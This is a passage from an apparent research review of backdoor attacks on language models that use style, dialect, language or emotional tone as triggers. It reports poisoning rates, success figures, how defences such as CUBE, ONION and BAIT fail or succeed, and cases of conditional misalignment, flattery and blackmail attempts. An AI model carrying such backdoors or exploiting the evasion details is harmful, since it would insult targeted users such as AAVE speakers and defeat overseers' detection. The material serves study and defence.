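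The effect is much smaller in ordinary replies. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 sentences, with the instruction written in AAVE or in standard English. Replies to the AAVE instruction expressed slightly more negative regard for the people described, by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Haq and Saldías also describe a "dialect jailbreak", but they base this on a comparison with users who stated their race. Gemma evaded the task 630 times when the user claimed to be a Black man, 116 times when the instruction was in AAVE and 95 times when it was in plain standard English. AAVE therefore didn't make Gemma more compliant than standard English did. Together, these results suggest that without poisoning, models are often biased against people who write AAVE but rarely insult them. The large scores after poisoning far exceed this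 baseline.

### When the victims supply the trigger

In most backdoor attacks, the attacker sends the triggered text and hopes that nobody else does. In the dialect attack, anyone who writes in AAVE activates the backdoor and is also its victim, so the attacker never needs to contact the model again. The false activation rate doesn't capture this harm because it counts only inputs without the intended trigger, and ordinary messages in AAVE contain that trigger.

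In *BadLingual*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed the same idea with whole languages. A model might respond normally in English but insult anyone who writes in German. They argue that earlier triggers can't single out a group this way because any user may set them off unknowingly, whereas only speakers of the chosen language can activate theirs.

Their attack also shows that such a backdoor may affect speakers only in some situations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of multiple-choice questions with German as the trigger, and the backdoor succeeded on 97.8% of further German questions from that set. On five other question sets, its success rate ranged from 4.6% to 69.6%. Additional training on deliberately difficult examples made the backdoor more general.

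A dialect identifies a group less precisely than a language does. German is recognisable in almost any sentence, but a short message from an AAVE speaker may have none of the dialect's features, such as "he be driving" for a habitual action or "he at home" without "is". Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Caricatures* that many but not all African Americans use the variety, and that some other people use it too. They also found text resembling it in companies' social media posts. A dialect trigger would therefore miss some members of the target group and affect people outside it.

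It's also unclear whether text by real speakers of the dialect would trigger the backdoor. GPT-4o wrote the poisoned prompts, and its imitation may exaggerate a few well-known features. Real tweets with standard English translations, like those in Kondapally and colleagues' experiment, would make a better test.

### Paraesthesia and emotional instructions

Liu and colleagues call their 2026 attack Paraesthesia. They describe emotions on two scales from psychology, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to agitated). Combining the two gives four tones, roughly hostile, cold, enthusiastic and humble.

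To make a poisoned example, the attacker has a language model rewrite an ordinary instruction eight times in the chosen tone. The attacker keeps the rewrite with the highest embedding similarity to the original, even if the similarity is below the target of 0.8.

This rule favours rewrites that leave the request unchanged and add emotion around it. One published example starts with "ALRIGHT, LISTEN HERE!", asks for a mock-up of a shopping app and ends with "NOW!" This is close to inserting a fixed phrase, except that the wording varies.

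The poison consisted of 364 instructions, 1% of the training set. For each one, the model learned to thank the user and declare that humanity should not dominate artificial intelligence. The success rate was above 99% in the four main models and at least 98.75% in three others, including Qwen3 8B. These are small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues haven't tested large ones.

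The backdoor also survived further training. After four more passes through clean instructions, it still succeeded 94.1% of the time in Llama 2 and 90.4% in Vicuna, more often than any of the six other triggers tested. Clean instructions are rarely angry, so training on them does little to weaken the model's response to anger. But the phrases inserted by the other triggers are also rare in clean data, so this can't fully explain the difference. The variety of the emotional wording may also have helped. Making Llama 2 choose its words more randomly had little effect, and the backdoor still succeeded 98.1% of the time at the most random setting.

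#### What sets it off

Liu and colleagues tested false activations on 200 instructions in three versions: the neutral original, an emotional rewrite, and that rewrite with the emotion removed. The emotional versions set off the backdoor 93 to 99% of the time, depending on the tone, while the other two never did. The paper's "average treatment effect" of 0.990 for hostile tone is just the difference between 99% and 0%.

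The third version is a useful control that many earlier experiments lacked. Since it has also been through a rewriting model, the backdoor can't be responding to machine rewriting in general, as BGMAttack's did. But if most of the emotion is in an added outburst, removing it mostly restores the original text. In that case, the control can't show whether the backdoor responds to an angry tone or to the capitals and exclamation marks that come with it.

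When the researchers normalised the surface features of emotional instructions, most still set off the backdoor, so it doesn't depend on typography alone. But when they added capitals, punctuation and emoji to neutral instructions without changing the words, 45.3% set it off. The model had evidently learned several overlapping cues.

That is a very high false activation rate for someone who habitually types in capitals. The 0% figure covers only tidy, neutral instructions like those in the training data. Liu and colleagues didn't test emotional messages that people had written themselves.

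### How models represent emotion

Liu and colleagues argue that emotion works as a trigger because models already represent it separately from meaning. They recorded Llama 2's internal activity for each text and plotted it with t-SNE, which places texts with similar activity near each other on a two-dimensional plot. The emotional instructions formed their own cluster, while the neutral ones and those with the emotion removed largely overlapped. This pattern held at the layers they show, from the middle of the network to the end.

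The map supports the modest claim that the network's activity differs between emotional and neutral versions of a request. Because t-SNE can exaggerate how compact and far apart clusters are, the map doesn't show that emotion is independent of everything else. It is also unclear whether the model that produced the map was already backdoored. The paper first presents the clusters as the observation that inspired the attack, which implies an unpoisoned model, but the layer-by-layer maps come from what it calls the target model. If that model was already backdoored, its training would have pushed emotional inputs apart from the rest.

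Other work gives firmer evidence that unpoisoned models represent emotion in an orderly way. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) extracted directions in the network's activity for a range of emotions and looked for axes that matched standard ratings of those emotions. Positions along the two axes correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and the emotions formed a circle much like the one psychologists use. According to *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), other researchers found 171 emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, also arranged mainly by valence and arousal.

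*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments in which artificially shifting a model's activity along these directions changed how often it flattered users or attempted blackmail. A backdoor could therefore link an existing signal to a new output, which may be easier than learning a new pattern from a few hundred examples. Nobody has shown that Paraesthesia works this way. One test would be to shift a backdoored model's activity along the anger direction while it reads a neutral instruction, and see whether the planted sentence appears.

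### Whether emotion is style or content

Finding an emotion direction doesn't settle whether emotion belongs to style. A calm sentence about grief and a furious request for a spreadsheet both involve emotion, but only the second expresses it purely through the manner of writing. A direction based on words like "joy" and "grief" may respond to both.

Whether tone counts as style also depends on the task. Liu and colleagues tested instructions, news topics and short questions, where the right answer is the same whether or not the writer is angry. In a support ticket, anger may be a sign that a customer is about to leave. In hate-speech detection, hostility is much of what the classifier has to detect. Making a polite post hostile would often change its correct label, and the experiment would have the same problem as one using a biblical rewrite that turns criticism into praise.

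Even in these tests, the rewrites sometimes add content. In one example, the rewrite of a request to correct a sentence adds an order to make it "snappy", which could mean a quick answer or a livelier sentence, but it still scores 0.95 for similarity. An insult or a deadline also adds information, though it doesn't change the task. The trigger in these experiments is therefore best described as a mixture of tone, typography and small additions, which the model can treat as irrelevant to the answer.

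Dialect is closer to style in that a speaker can say the same thing in AAVE or standard English. But the choice can also signal who the speaker is and which community they belong to.

### Rarity, control and who gets hurt

Both triggers are rare in training data but not among real users. Deas and colleagues classified between 0.0009% and 0.18% of the documents in twelve large training collections as AAVE. These figures are probably too high, because native speakers who checked samples from one collection found features of the dialect in fewer than half. A fine-tuning set like Dolly may contain hardly any AAVE, so little in it would counteract a few hundred toxic examples. But the share of users who write AAVE is surely far higher than the share of documents. Alpaca's instructions are similarly unrepresentative, because they are neutral in tone and real users sometimes write angrily.

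An attacker can control an emotional trigger more easily than a dialect trigger, because anyone can write an angry message and choose when to send it. Paraesthesia could therefore deliver a planted link just as BadStyle does. However, the attacker can't stop other angry users from activating the backdoor, and their complaints might expose it. When an attack targets speakers of a dialect, the victims determine when the backdoor activates. Wei and colleagues' objection that frequent false activations make a backdoor useless doesn't apply here, because the attacker wants as many speakers as possible to activate it. The backdoor could still be discovered, and a model that uses slurs will attract attention sooner than one that is slightly condescending.

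Almost anyone can set off an emotional trigger when upset, and may get a normal answer by rephrasing the request calmly. A dialect trigger affects the same people repeatedly, and they can avoid it only by giving up their usual way of writing, if they ever find out what causes the insults.

The two groups of victims may also overlap. The unpoisoned models in Kondapally and colleagues' experiment rated AAVE tweets as ruder and more aggressive than standard English versions with the same intent. If a backdoor triggered by hostility relies on the same judgement, it would misfire more often on AAVE speakers who aren't angry. Researchers could test this with the tweet pairs, but nobody seems to have done so.

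## Defences, and what they show about what the network learned

Most defences check for an expected side effect of a trigger, such as an improbable word in the text or unusual activity in the network, and few check for a particular style. Whether a defence works against a style trigger therefore gives some clue to what the network has learned.

### Filters for odd words

ONION removes any word that makes a text much less probable, such as a stray "cf", before the text reaches the classifier. In the original StyleBkd experiments, ONION lowered success rates by an average of 66.92 points for rare-word triggers, 45.49 points for an inserted sentence, and only 0.83 points for style triggers.

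Wei and colleagues found much the same in 2026, using newer models to calculate perplexity. ONION flagged 78.5 to 83% of the texts containing a rare word. It flagged none of the biblical texts, fewer than the 1.5 to 3% it flagged among ordinary texts. Informal style was the easiest of the six styles to catch, but ONION never flagged more than 11% of the informal texts.

A language model estimates how probable each word is from the words around it. In a sentence that already contains "thou", "hath" is quite likely, and deleting it doesn't make the rest more probable, so ONION keeps it. ONION's failure therefore doesn't show whether the network relies on particular words. A classifier could depend entirely on "hath", because the word is rare in film reviews even though it fits the sentence it appears in.

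### Clustering the training data

CUBE filters the training set before the final training. It groups texts whose representations in the network lie close together and deletes the outliers, on the assumption that poisoned texts form a group of their own. You and Lowd tested CUBE, BadActs and MDP on SST-2 at a 5% poisoning rate. BadActs and MDP work on inputs to the finished model. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent.

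| Trigger | No defence | CUBE | BadActs | MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 95.7 | 95.2 | 60.9 | 80.2 |
| LLMBkd, Bible | 99.6 | 6.0 | 42.7 | 78.3 |
| Old-fashioned diction | 99.7 | 43.5 | 79.5 | 87.1 |
| LLMBkd, tweets | 95.9 | 0.0 | 59.4 | 37.0 |
| Internet slang | 97.3 | 38.9 | 71.3 | 83.0 |
| Short, choppy sentences | 99.8 | 32.0 | 44.6 | 68.5 |

CUBE effectively removed the backdoors that used a whole register. The 6.0% left for biblical style is about the same as an unpoisoned classifier's error rate on ordinary reviews. Llama 3's biblical reviews read fluently, so a filter that checks one text at a time misses them. But their representations inside the network share something that other reviews lack, so they form a cluster that is easy to spot. Human readers noticed the inserted sentence more easily than any other trigger, but CUBE barely weakened that backdoor, perhaps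 because the rest of each review was unchanged and its representation stayed close to those of clean reviews.

Single traits were harder to remove, and we can't tell from the published averages which of two explanations is right. A weaker style may form a looser cluster, of which CUBE deletes only a part. Or CUBE may have worked completely in some of the five training runs behind each average and failed in others. If it cut internet slang to zero in three runs and left it at 97.3% in two, the average would be 38.9%, which is the published figure. The same split gives 43.5% for old-fashioned diction if the three successful runs ended at 6.0%, as the full biblical style did.

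The cluster probably also has to be large enough. You and colleagues had earlier tested CUBE with 1% poison written by GPT-3.5. CUBE reduced the biblical attack's success on SST-2 only from 96.7% to 55.5% and had no effect on HSOL or ToxiGen, where the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. On AG News, the rate fell from 99.9% to 17.6%. At 1%, AG News has 1,080 poisoned stories, while the three smaller data sets have between 58 and 72 poisoned texts each. The successful test on SST-2 had 346 poisoned texts.

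A trigger that resembles the target class can also escape a defence. With 5% of AG News poisoned, CUBE cut the success rate of eight of the twelve single-trait backdoors to 22% or less, but the one triggered by political terminology still worked 96.8% of the time. The target label was "world", and genuine world news is full of political terms, so the poisoned stories were probably hard to distinguish from it.

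CUBE looks much weaker on the blog data, but this may be misleading. Ten of the twelve single traits ended up between 48.8% and 54.2%, a suspiciously narrow range for such different triggers. An unpoisoned classifier already gets 44.8% of the blog posts wrong, so most of what remained could be ordinary errors.

*Patronus* (2025) reports a similar clustering among inputs. Clean texts were widely scattered in the network's representation space, while restyled ones formed a dense group some distance away. The paper suggests monitoring inputs for this clustering before the model processes them. If an attacker sent only one restyled text, however, there would be a single distant point and no cluster to detect. A distant point also isn't proof of an attack, because BERT can learn to separate biblical rewrites from ordinary reviews without any backdoor.

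### Correcting activations and masking words

BadActs corrects a network's activations as it processes an input, without changing the training data. It finds the normal range of each activation on clean text and pulls abnormal values back towards that range. On SST-2, this more than halved the success rate of the biblical-style trigger, but clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.4%, or about 142 more mistakes on the 1,821 test reviews. Evidently, BadActs also treats some activations from ordinary reviews as abnormal.

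The results varied widely between data sets. On AG News, BadActs reduced the success rate of the biblical-style attack from 100% to 8.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points. On the blog data, the attack still succeeded on every text.

MDP hides some of the words in a text and measures how much the network's representation changes, using a few clean examples for comparison. Hiding part of a trigger should cause an unusually large change. On SST-2, the defence barely changed clean accuracy, but it worked well against only some triggers. It reduced the attack success rate of the tweet style from 95.9% to 37.0%, while the biblical style still succeeded 78.3% of the time. A tweet often has one or two hashtags that masking can hide, whereas a biblical sentence may combine archaic words, inverted syntax and a solemn tone, so hiding one feature leaves the others.

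Two older defences, RAP and STRIP, alter an input and check whether the label stays suspiciously stable. Attacks that used biblical style as the trigger still succeeded at least 96% of the time against both.

### Changing what the network trains on

Shen and colleagues proposed Trigger Breaker, which disrupts the poisoned examples during training in two ways. The first is to average the representations of two training texts, v₁ and v₂, along with their labels:

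v = ½v₁ + ½v₂,  y = ½y₁ + ½y₂

One defence averages training examples and their labels. If a review written in biblical style and labelled "positive" is averaged with an ordinary complaint, the network has to learn a half-positive label from a diluted style. A second defence shuffles the words of a training text into random order, which destroys its syntax but keeps its vocabulary.

For BERT on SST-2, Trigger Breaker reportedly reduced the gap between the poisoned and unpoisoned models on biblical text from 14.72 points to 2.14. Clean accuracy was 90.42%, slightly above the undefended model's 88.58%. But the 14.72-point gap depends on the doubtful claim that an unpoisoned BERT mislabels 79.98% of the biblical reviews. If the defended model was measured against the same figure, a 2.14-point gap means the attack still succeeded about 78% or 82% of the time, depending on which model made more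 errors. If an unpoisoned BERT actually mislabels only about 20% of the reviews, most of the backdoor would have survived.

REACT, the defence that You and colleagues proposed alongside LLMBkd, has a firmer basis. Once the victim has noticed an attack and collected some examples, they write new texts in the same style, give them correct labels other than the target, and retrain the classifier. With r of these "antidotes" for each poisoned text, the share of such texts in the training set that carry the target label is

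1 / (1 + r)

At the ratio of 0.8 used in the main tests, this is 56%, so the style only weakly predicts the label and the network has to rely more on content. For SST-2 with 1% poison, reaching that ratio takes only about 55 antidotes.

The table gives the success rate of biblical style with 1% poison, in per cent.

| Data set | No defence | REACT |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.7 | 50.7 |
| HSOL | 99.9 | 4.8 |
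| ToxiGen | 99.0 | 25.8 |
| AG News | 99.9 | 37.7 |

Clean accuracy changed by no more than about half a point. REACT did best on HSOL, possibly because abusive tweets contain obvious abusive words, which the network can easily learn to use instead of style. It did worst on SST-2, where sentiment is subtler and the attacker had chosen poisoned reviews that are hard for an unpoisoned model to classify. REACT is the only one of these defences that requires knowing the style in advance, so it can repair a model after an attack but can't detect the attack.

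### Rewriting the input

A defender can try to remove a style trigger by rewriting each input before classification. *ParaFuzz* (2023) uses ChatGPT for this. Paraphrasing should remove the attacker's label from a triggered text but leave an ordinary text's label unchanged, so a change of label is a warning sign.

It is hard to find a paraphrasing prompt that removes the trigger but keeps the meaning, so *ParaFuzz* changes the prompt repeatedly and keeps the versions that detect the most triggered texts. In a test on one backdoored model, three searches that started from prompts for different styles all reached an F1 score above 90%. The searches were tuned and scored on the same 50 clean and 50 poisoned texts, so the result is optimistic. A defender who doesn't know the trigger may also have no poisoned texts to tune on.

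Having a chatbot rewrite each customer's message in plain prose has a good chance of removing a biblical English trigger, because the chatbot will rarely write "hath". It may miss subtler habits, since Krishna and colleagues found that a classifier could still detect the original style in many paraphrases meant to be neutral. The defence could backfire badly against BGMAttack, whose trigger is ChatGPT's way of paraphrasing, because running every message through ChatGPT could add the trigger to all of them.

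### Removing parts of the network

Pruning is based on the assumption that a backdoor sits in parts of the network that are hardly used for ordinary text. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) tested pruning on BERT models that already contained a backdoor. The defender had about 60,000 clean film reviews for further training but didn't know the trigger. The researchers removed attention heads, the components that combine information from different words, and stopped when accuracy on clean data fell below 85%.

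The best pruning method against StyleBkd left a success rate of 28.11%, compared with 35.37% after ordinary fine-tuning on the clean reviews. Clean accuracy was 92.83%, half a point higher than without pruning. But fine-tuning with a higher learning rate, which makes bigger adjustments at each step, achieved 28.22% without removing any heads, though it lowered clean accuracy by about one point. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a style backdoor occupies particular heads. If an unpoisoned BERT gets 17 to 20% of reviews rewritten in the trigger style wrong, as other experiments suggest, fine-tuning alone removed most of the backdoor.

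### Scanning a generative model for the planted text

The evidence from clustering comes mostly from small classifiers and may not carry over to models that generate text. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) tested CUBE on Vicuna-7B, a chat model, with inserted triggers. On one set of questions, CUBE's clusters had negative silhouette scores, meaning texts tended to lie closer to a neighbouring cluster than to their own. CUBE also mistook many clean examples for poison. The paper's own method separated clean and poisoned examples much better, so they did differ in ways that CUBE's representations didn't capture well.

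BAIT avoids the problem by looking for the planted output instead of the trigger. It searches for text that the model completes with unusual confidence after many different ordinary inputs, as a backdoored model does with a memorised link.

Wei and colleagues tested BAIT on 360 backdoored models, ten for each combination of nine triggers and four base models. It recovered the planted text from 329 of them, or 91%. It did worse with rare words (80%) and biblical style (82.5%) than with poetry or informal style (97.5% each), so an inconspicuous trigger did not protect the attacker. It also recovered the text from all ten LLaMA-3.1 models that used ChatGPT's paraphrases as the trigger, although that backdoor worked only 14.9% of the time.

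Wei and colleagues also showed that an attacker who disguises the backdoor can make BAIT miss most of these models. BAIT can raise false alarms on unpoisoned models, and it can only find backdoors that produce a fixed output. The attack on speakers of African American Vernacular English trained models on a variety of toxic replies, so there is no single string for BAIT to recover.

### Style or telltale words

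Some of these results bear on whether a network learns biblical style as a whole or only its archaic words. *Patronus* compared restyled texts with the originals using Jaccard similarity, the number of different words two texts share divided by the number of different words across the two, and found values close to zero. A change of style this large almost always changes the vocabulary too, so the network could learn to respond to any of many new words.

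A defence called BKI provides the most direct evidence about keywords. It looks for words that have an unusually strong effect on the network's internal activity and deletes the training texts that contain them. In You and colleagues' tests with 1% poison, BKI reduced the success rate of the biblical-style attack on SST-2 from 96.7% to 55.6%, so keywords probably mattered there. But it had practically no effect on the other three data sets, and You and Lowd found no effect on SST-2 with 5% poison. If the network had depended on one word, deleting every training text with that word should have removed the backdoor. However, BKI may have picked the wrong words, so its failures are weaker evidence than its one partial success.

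MDP's trouble with biblical style also suggests that the network uses several cues. Those cues could still all be words, since a review with "lo", "doth" and "unto" remains recognisable as biblical after one of them is removed.

*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) gives clearer evidence of what the classifier responds to. Its method replaces a text's content words, such as nouns, with unrelated ones but keeps the sentence structure. If the label doesn't change, the classifier was probably responding to something other than content. The method caught 87 to 90% of StyleBkd's triggered texts on DBpedia14, a collection of encyclopedia entries. On SST-2, where the attack succeeded only 65.9% of the time, the defence caught fewer than half. The DBpedia14 result suggests that the trigger mostly survives when content words are replaced. It could still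 depend on grammatical words like "thou", which are among the most recognisable parts of biblical English.

Shuffling would be a good test of whether word order matters, because it leaves the vocabulary intact. Shen and colleagues report that shuffling alone reduced the gap for biblical style from 14.72 points to 3.14, which would mean that it matters a great deal. But this result depends on the same doubtful baseline as the rest of their figures.

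You and Lowd's short, choppy sentences worked as a trigger, so networks can learn a style that has no vocabulary of its own. The full biblical register may also give the network more to learn from than archaic words, because CUBE separated it from clean reviews more easily than it separated old-fashioned diction, which keeps many of those words. But the full register may simply contain more of them.

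Most plausibly, the network learns whatever mixture of words, punctuation and syntax predicts the label, and the mixture differs between data sets. A researcher could measure how much each contributes by replacing the archaic words in biblical-style reviews with modern ones while keeping the syntax, and then adding archaic words to plain reviews. Liu and colleagues took a similar approach to separate wording from typography in emotional instructions.

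### The defences compared

Success rates in the table refer to biblical style unless it says otherwise.

| Defence | Assumption | Result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | The trigger contains a word that is odd in its context | StyleBkd's success fell by 0.83 points on average | About 2 points of clean accuracy on SST-2 |
| CUBE | Poisoned texts form their own cluster | 99.6% to 6.0% on SST-2; old-fashioned diction only to 43.5% | Under 1 point of clean accuracy; often misses small amounts of poison |
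| BadActs | Triggers cause abnormal activations | 99.6% to 42.7% on SST-2 | 7.8 points of clean accuracy |
| MDP | Hiding part of a trigger changes the representation sharply | 99.6% to 78.3% on SST-2; tweets to 37.0% | Almost no clean accuracy |
| Trigger Breaker | Mixing and shuffling texts breaks the trigger | Gap to an unpoisoned model fell from 14.72 to 2.14 points | No loss of clean accuracy; baseline in doubt |
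| REACT | The victim has already identified the style | 96.7% to 50.7% on SST-2; 99.9% to 4.8% on HSOL | Almost no clean accuracy; can't discover an attack |
| Paraphrasing inputs | Rewriting removes the trigger and keeps the meaning | F1 above 90% in a test on one model | A chatbot must rewrite every input |
| Pruning | The backdoor sits in dispensable attention heads | 28.11%, against 35.37% after fine-tuning alone | No loss of clean accuracy; a higher learning rate does as well |
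| BAIT | The planted output is a fixed text | Found 91% of undisguised backdoored models, across all triggers | False alarms; disguise lowers the rate |

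## When the trigger is also an ordinary feature of the data

Most of these defences assume that poisoned text stands out from ordinary text. But a model can also learn to link a style with an output when nobody has tampered with the data. Researchers call such a link a spurious correlation if it holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. According to *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), only a few studies have looked at backdoors as spurious correlations. If a planted style trigger is just another spurious correlation, it's unclear what a defender should look for.

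### Triggers that nobody planted

Tülu 3, an open chat model from the research institute Ai2, sometimes answers very formally worded questions with code, even when they have nothing to do with programming. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced this behavior to the training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses come from a single collection of coding exercises. Developers assemble training data from many such collections, and each has quirks that its makers did not intend models to learn.

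Formatting can have the same effect. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics collections, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the others. Most of that collection's answers also use a Python library that Tülu 3 can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to other problems without changing their content, Tülu 3 used the library 50% more often, made up its output and got more answers wrong.

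In another test, the researchers gave 1,500 logic questions the same layout as the data-extraction tasks in Tülu 3's training data. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2, which had different training data, hardly changed. It serves as a control, much as an unpoisoned model would, and shows that the layout didn't simply make the questions harder.

Accidental triggers can also set off much worse behaviour. Betley and colleagues had earlier found emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without being asked, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4o trained this way gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts suggested programming.

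In their own experiments, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard test questions, so a developer would probably have considered it safe. With a system prompt requiring it to answer the same questions as Python strings, the rate rose to 22.3%. They compare this to a backdoor that the model has learned by accident. They included the insecure code deliberately, but the training data contained no instruction to behave badly when answering in Python strings.

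Other researchers have found that the form of a prompt matters. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), models trained on harmful tutoring misbehaved much more on tutoring prompts than models trained on harmful critiques did. The subject of the prompt made relatively little difference. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the training prompts, but not their content, can greatly change how much misalignment the training produces.

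### Can a detector tell the difference?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data or the attack, no detector can separate a backdoor trigger from a natural feature. In the first of two supporting experiments on images, they pasted hats onto some of the cats in a training set and kept the correct label, "cat". The trained network then tended to label other things in hats as cats. Cats do sometimes wear hats, so the altered pictures are plausible as well as correctly labelled, much like correctly labelled praise in biblical English.

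The second experiment used unaltered training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph made an ordinary classifier label the image "tennis ball". An earlier study similarly found that antlers make classifiers more likely to answer "deer". An attacker can exploit such a feature in the same way as a planted trigger.

Every defence therefore has to assume something, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. CUBE, for example, assumes that poisoned texts form their own cluster, and it failed when the trigger was political terminology and the target label was "world".

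Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on examples with a given feature when k of its training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

In a successful attack, the trigger has no effect when k is zero and activates the backdoor once k is large, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. A picture of grass, by contrast, adds very little to what a network has already learned from thousands of others.

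To estimate the strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of each poisoned data set. They then deleted the examples that contributed most to the strongest features, usually a tenth of the data. In eight tests, this raised accuracy on triggered images to at least 83%, up from a range of 11% to 76%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

In one test, the trigger's estimated strength was at first almost zero, because the networks had already learned it so well that more examples made no difference. Training on smaller parts of the data solved this. A style trigger could cause the same problem, since LLMBkd needed only 69 reviews in a biblical style to succeed 92% of the time. But the strength estimates were tested only on images, and training 100,000 language models would be far too expensive.

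The method also doesn't test whether a feature was planted. If a natural feature is stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason why a defence should then pick out the planted one.

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, take a similar view of text. They compare backdoors with a well-known flaw in data sets for judging whether one sentence contradicts another. Words like "nobody" and "never" are so common in the contradictory pairs that models learn to answer "contradiction" whenever they appear. Their defence looks for any word or grammatical pattern that is too closely tied to one label, using the score

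z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of training texts with the feature, p̂ is the share of those texts that have the label, and p is the share of all training texts that have the label. The defence deletes texts whose features have extreme scores.

On SST-2, with 20% of the data poisoned, this cut the success rate of the syntactic trigger from 95.9% to 29.7%, compared with 16.9% for an unpoisoned model. It also deleted about a quarter of the clean reviews. On AG News, it removed nearly 93% of the poisoned stories, but the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time because the rest were enough to plant the backdoor. He and colleagues didn't test a style trigger. They tried to reproduce KALLIMA, the back-translation attack, but couldn't get the code.

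A high score shows that a feature predicts the label in this data set, but someone still has to decide whether the feature is a useful clue, an accident or a trigger. The score is based on the assumption that a legitimate feature should be equally common under every label, which can't be right for sentiment, where "dreadful" ought to predict a negative review.

### Intent, rarity, cause and harm

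The most obvious difference between a backdoor and an accident is that someone planted the backdoor on purpose. Intent matters for assigning blame, but it leaves no trace in the model. If a church film club had sincerely written the biblical rave reviews, training on them would have produced the same classifier. An attacker can also have bad intentions without planting anything, as the tennis ball example shows.

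Some cases fall in between. Dubiński and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. When a prompt asked for that format, the trained model took on Hitler's persona and gave broadly misaligned answers. Otherwise it behaved normally. The researchers chose the trigger, but the broad misalignment was not in the training answers.

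A defender can at least measure how rare a feature is. But many harmless features are rare too, and Khaddaj and colleagues point out that image classifiers need a lot of these rare features to do well. Triggers can also be common, or rare only in the training data. For example, the dialect used as a trigger in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* hardly appears in instruction data, but many people write it every day.

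A third test is to remove the suspicious examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away. Murray and colleagues did this with an accidental trigger. About 250 of Tülu 3's 940,000 training prompts are questions that credit someone with an invention they didn't make, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers correct the mistake. The model learned from these to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Training with fewer of these examples or adding questions about real inventions with correct answers made the error less common.

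The 250 prompts therefore caused the behaviour, though nobody was attacking the model. Removing examples can show that particular texts created a link, and testing an unpoisoned model, as Shen and colleagues recommend, can show that the errors would have happened anyway. But every feature a model learns comes from some of its training examples, so a causal effect doesn't make those examples poison. The removal test also requires a defender to already have a group of suspicious texts.

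Harm doesn't distinguish backdoors from accidental habits either. Tülu 3's accidental habits make its answers worse, while *Backdoor4Good* (2026) is a benchmark for beneficial uses of backdoors. A company could plant a backdoor in its own model for a good reason, and the mechanism would be the same as in a malicious one.

A trigger is planted if someone added examples to create the link between a style and a label, and the link wouldn't exist without them. A detector that has only the finished data set can't observe how the link arose. It can measure how common a style is and how well it predicts a label, which largely determine how useful the style is to an attacker.

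### A rare register and a common one

Suppose that half of the 6,920 SST-2 reviews are positive and that ten of them happen to sound biblical, five positive and five negative. An attacker adds 346 biblical reviews labelled "positive", or 5% of the clean data. Suppose instead that the attacker chooses informal English, which 2,000 of the reviews already use, again half of them positive. The same 346 reviews then have a much smaller effect:

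| | Biblical | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews before the attack | 5 of 10 (50%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) |
| Positive reviews after the attack | 351 of 356 (98.6%) | 1,346 of 2,346 (57.4%) |
| Odds of "positive", given the style | 70 to 1 | 1.35 to 1 |
| He and colleagues' z | 17.5 | 4.8 |

A complaint's content might make "negative" 20 times as likely as "positive". If a classifier simply multiplied the odds from content and style, biblical English would outweigh the content and make "positive" more than 3 times as likely as "negative". Informal English would barely matter, and "negative" would still be about 15 times as likely as "positive". Real networks can combine evidence in more complicated ways, but the example shows why a rare register makes a strong trigger. Only five biblical complaints contradict the attacker's examples, compared with a thousand informal ones.

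Using wrong labels doesn't make the informal trigger effective. If all 346 added reviews were complaints labelled "positive", 98.6% of the biblical complaints in the training set would be labelled positive, but only 25.7% of the informal ones would be. A classifier that couldn't tell the attacker's informal complaints from the others would make the fewest mistakes by labelling all informal complaints negative.

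In You and Lowd's experiments, however, internet slang succeeded 97.3% of the time at this poisoning rate, probably because the network could learn a narrower feature than informal writing in general. Llama 3 wrote the poisoned reviews, and its slang is probably more uniform than the casual English of real reviewers and much rarer in SST-2. The calculation for informal English applies only if the network can't learn such a feature.

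A style can also be rare in the training data but common where the model is used. Legal style was probably an example in the experiments by Wei and colleagues, where ordinary support tickets triggered the backdoor.

#### What extra training pressure can change

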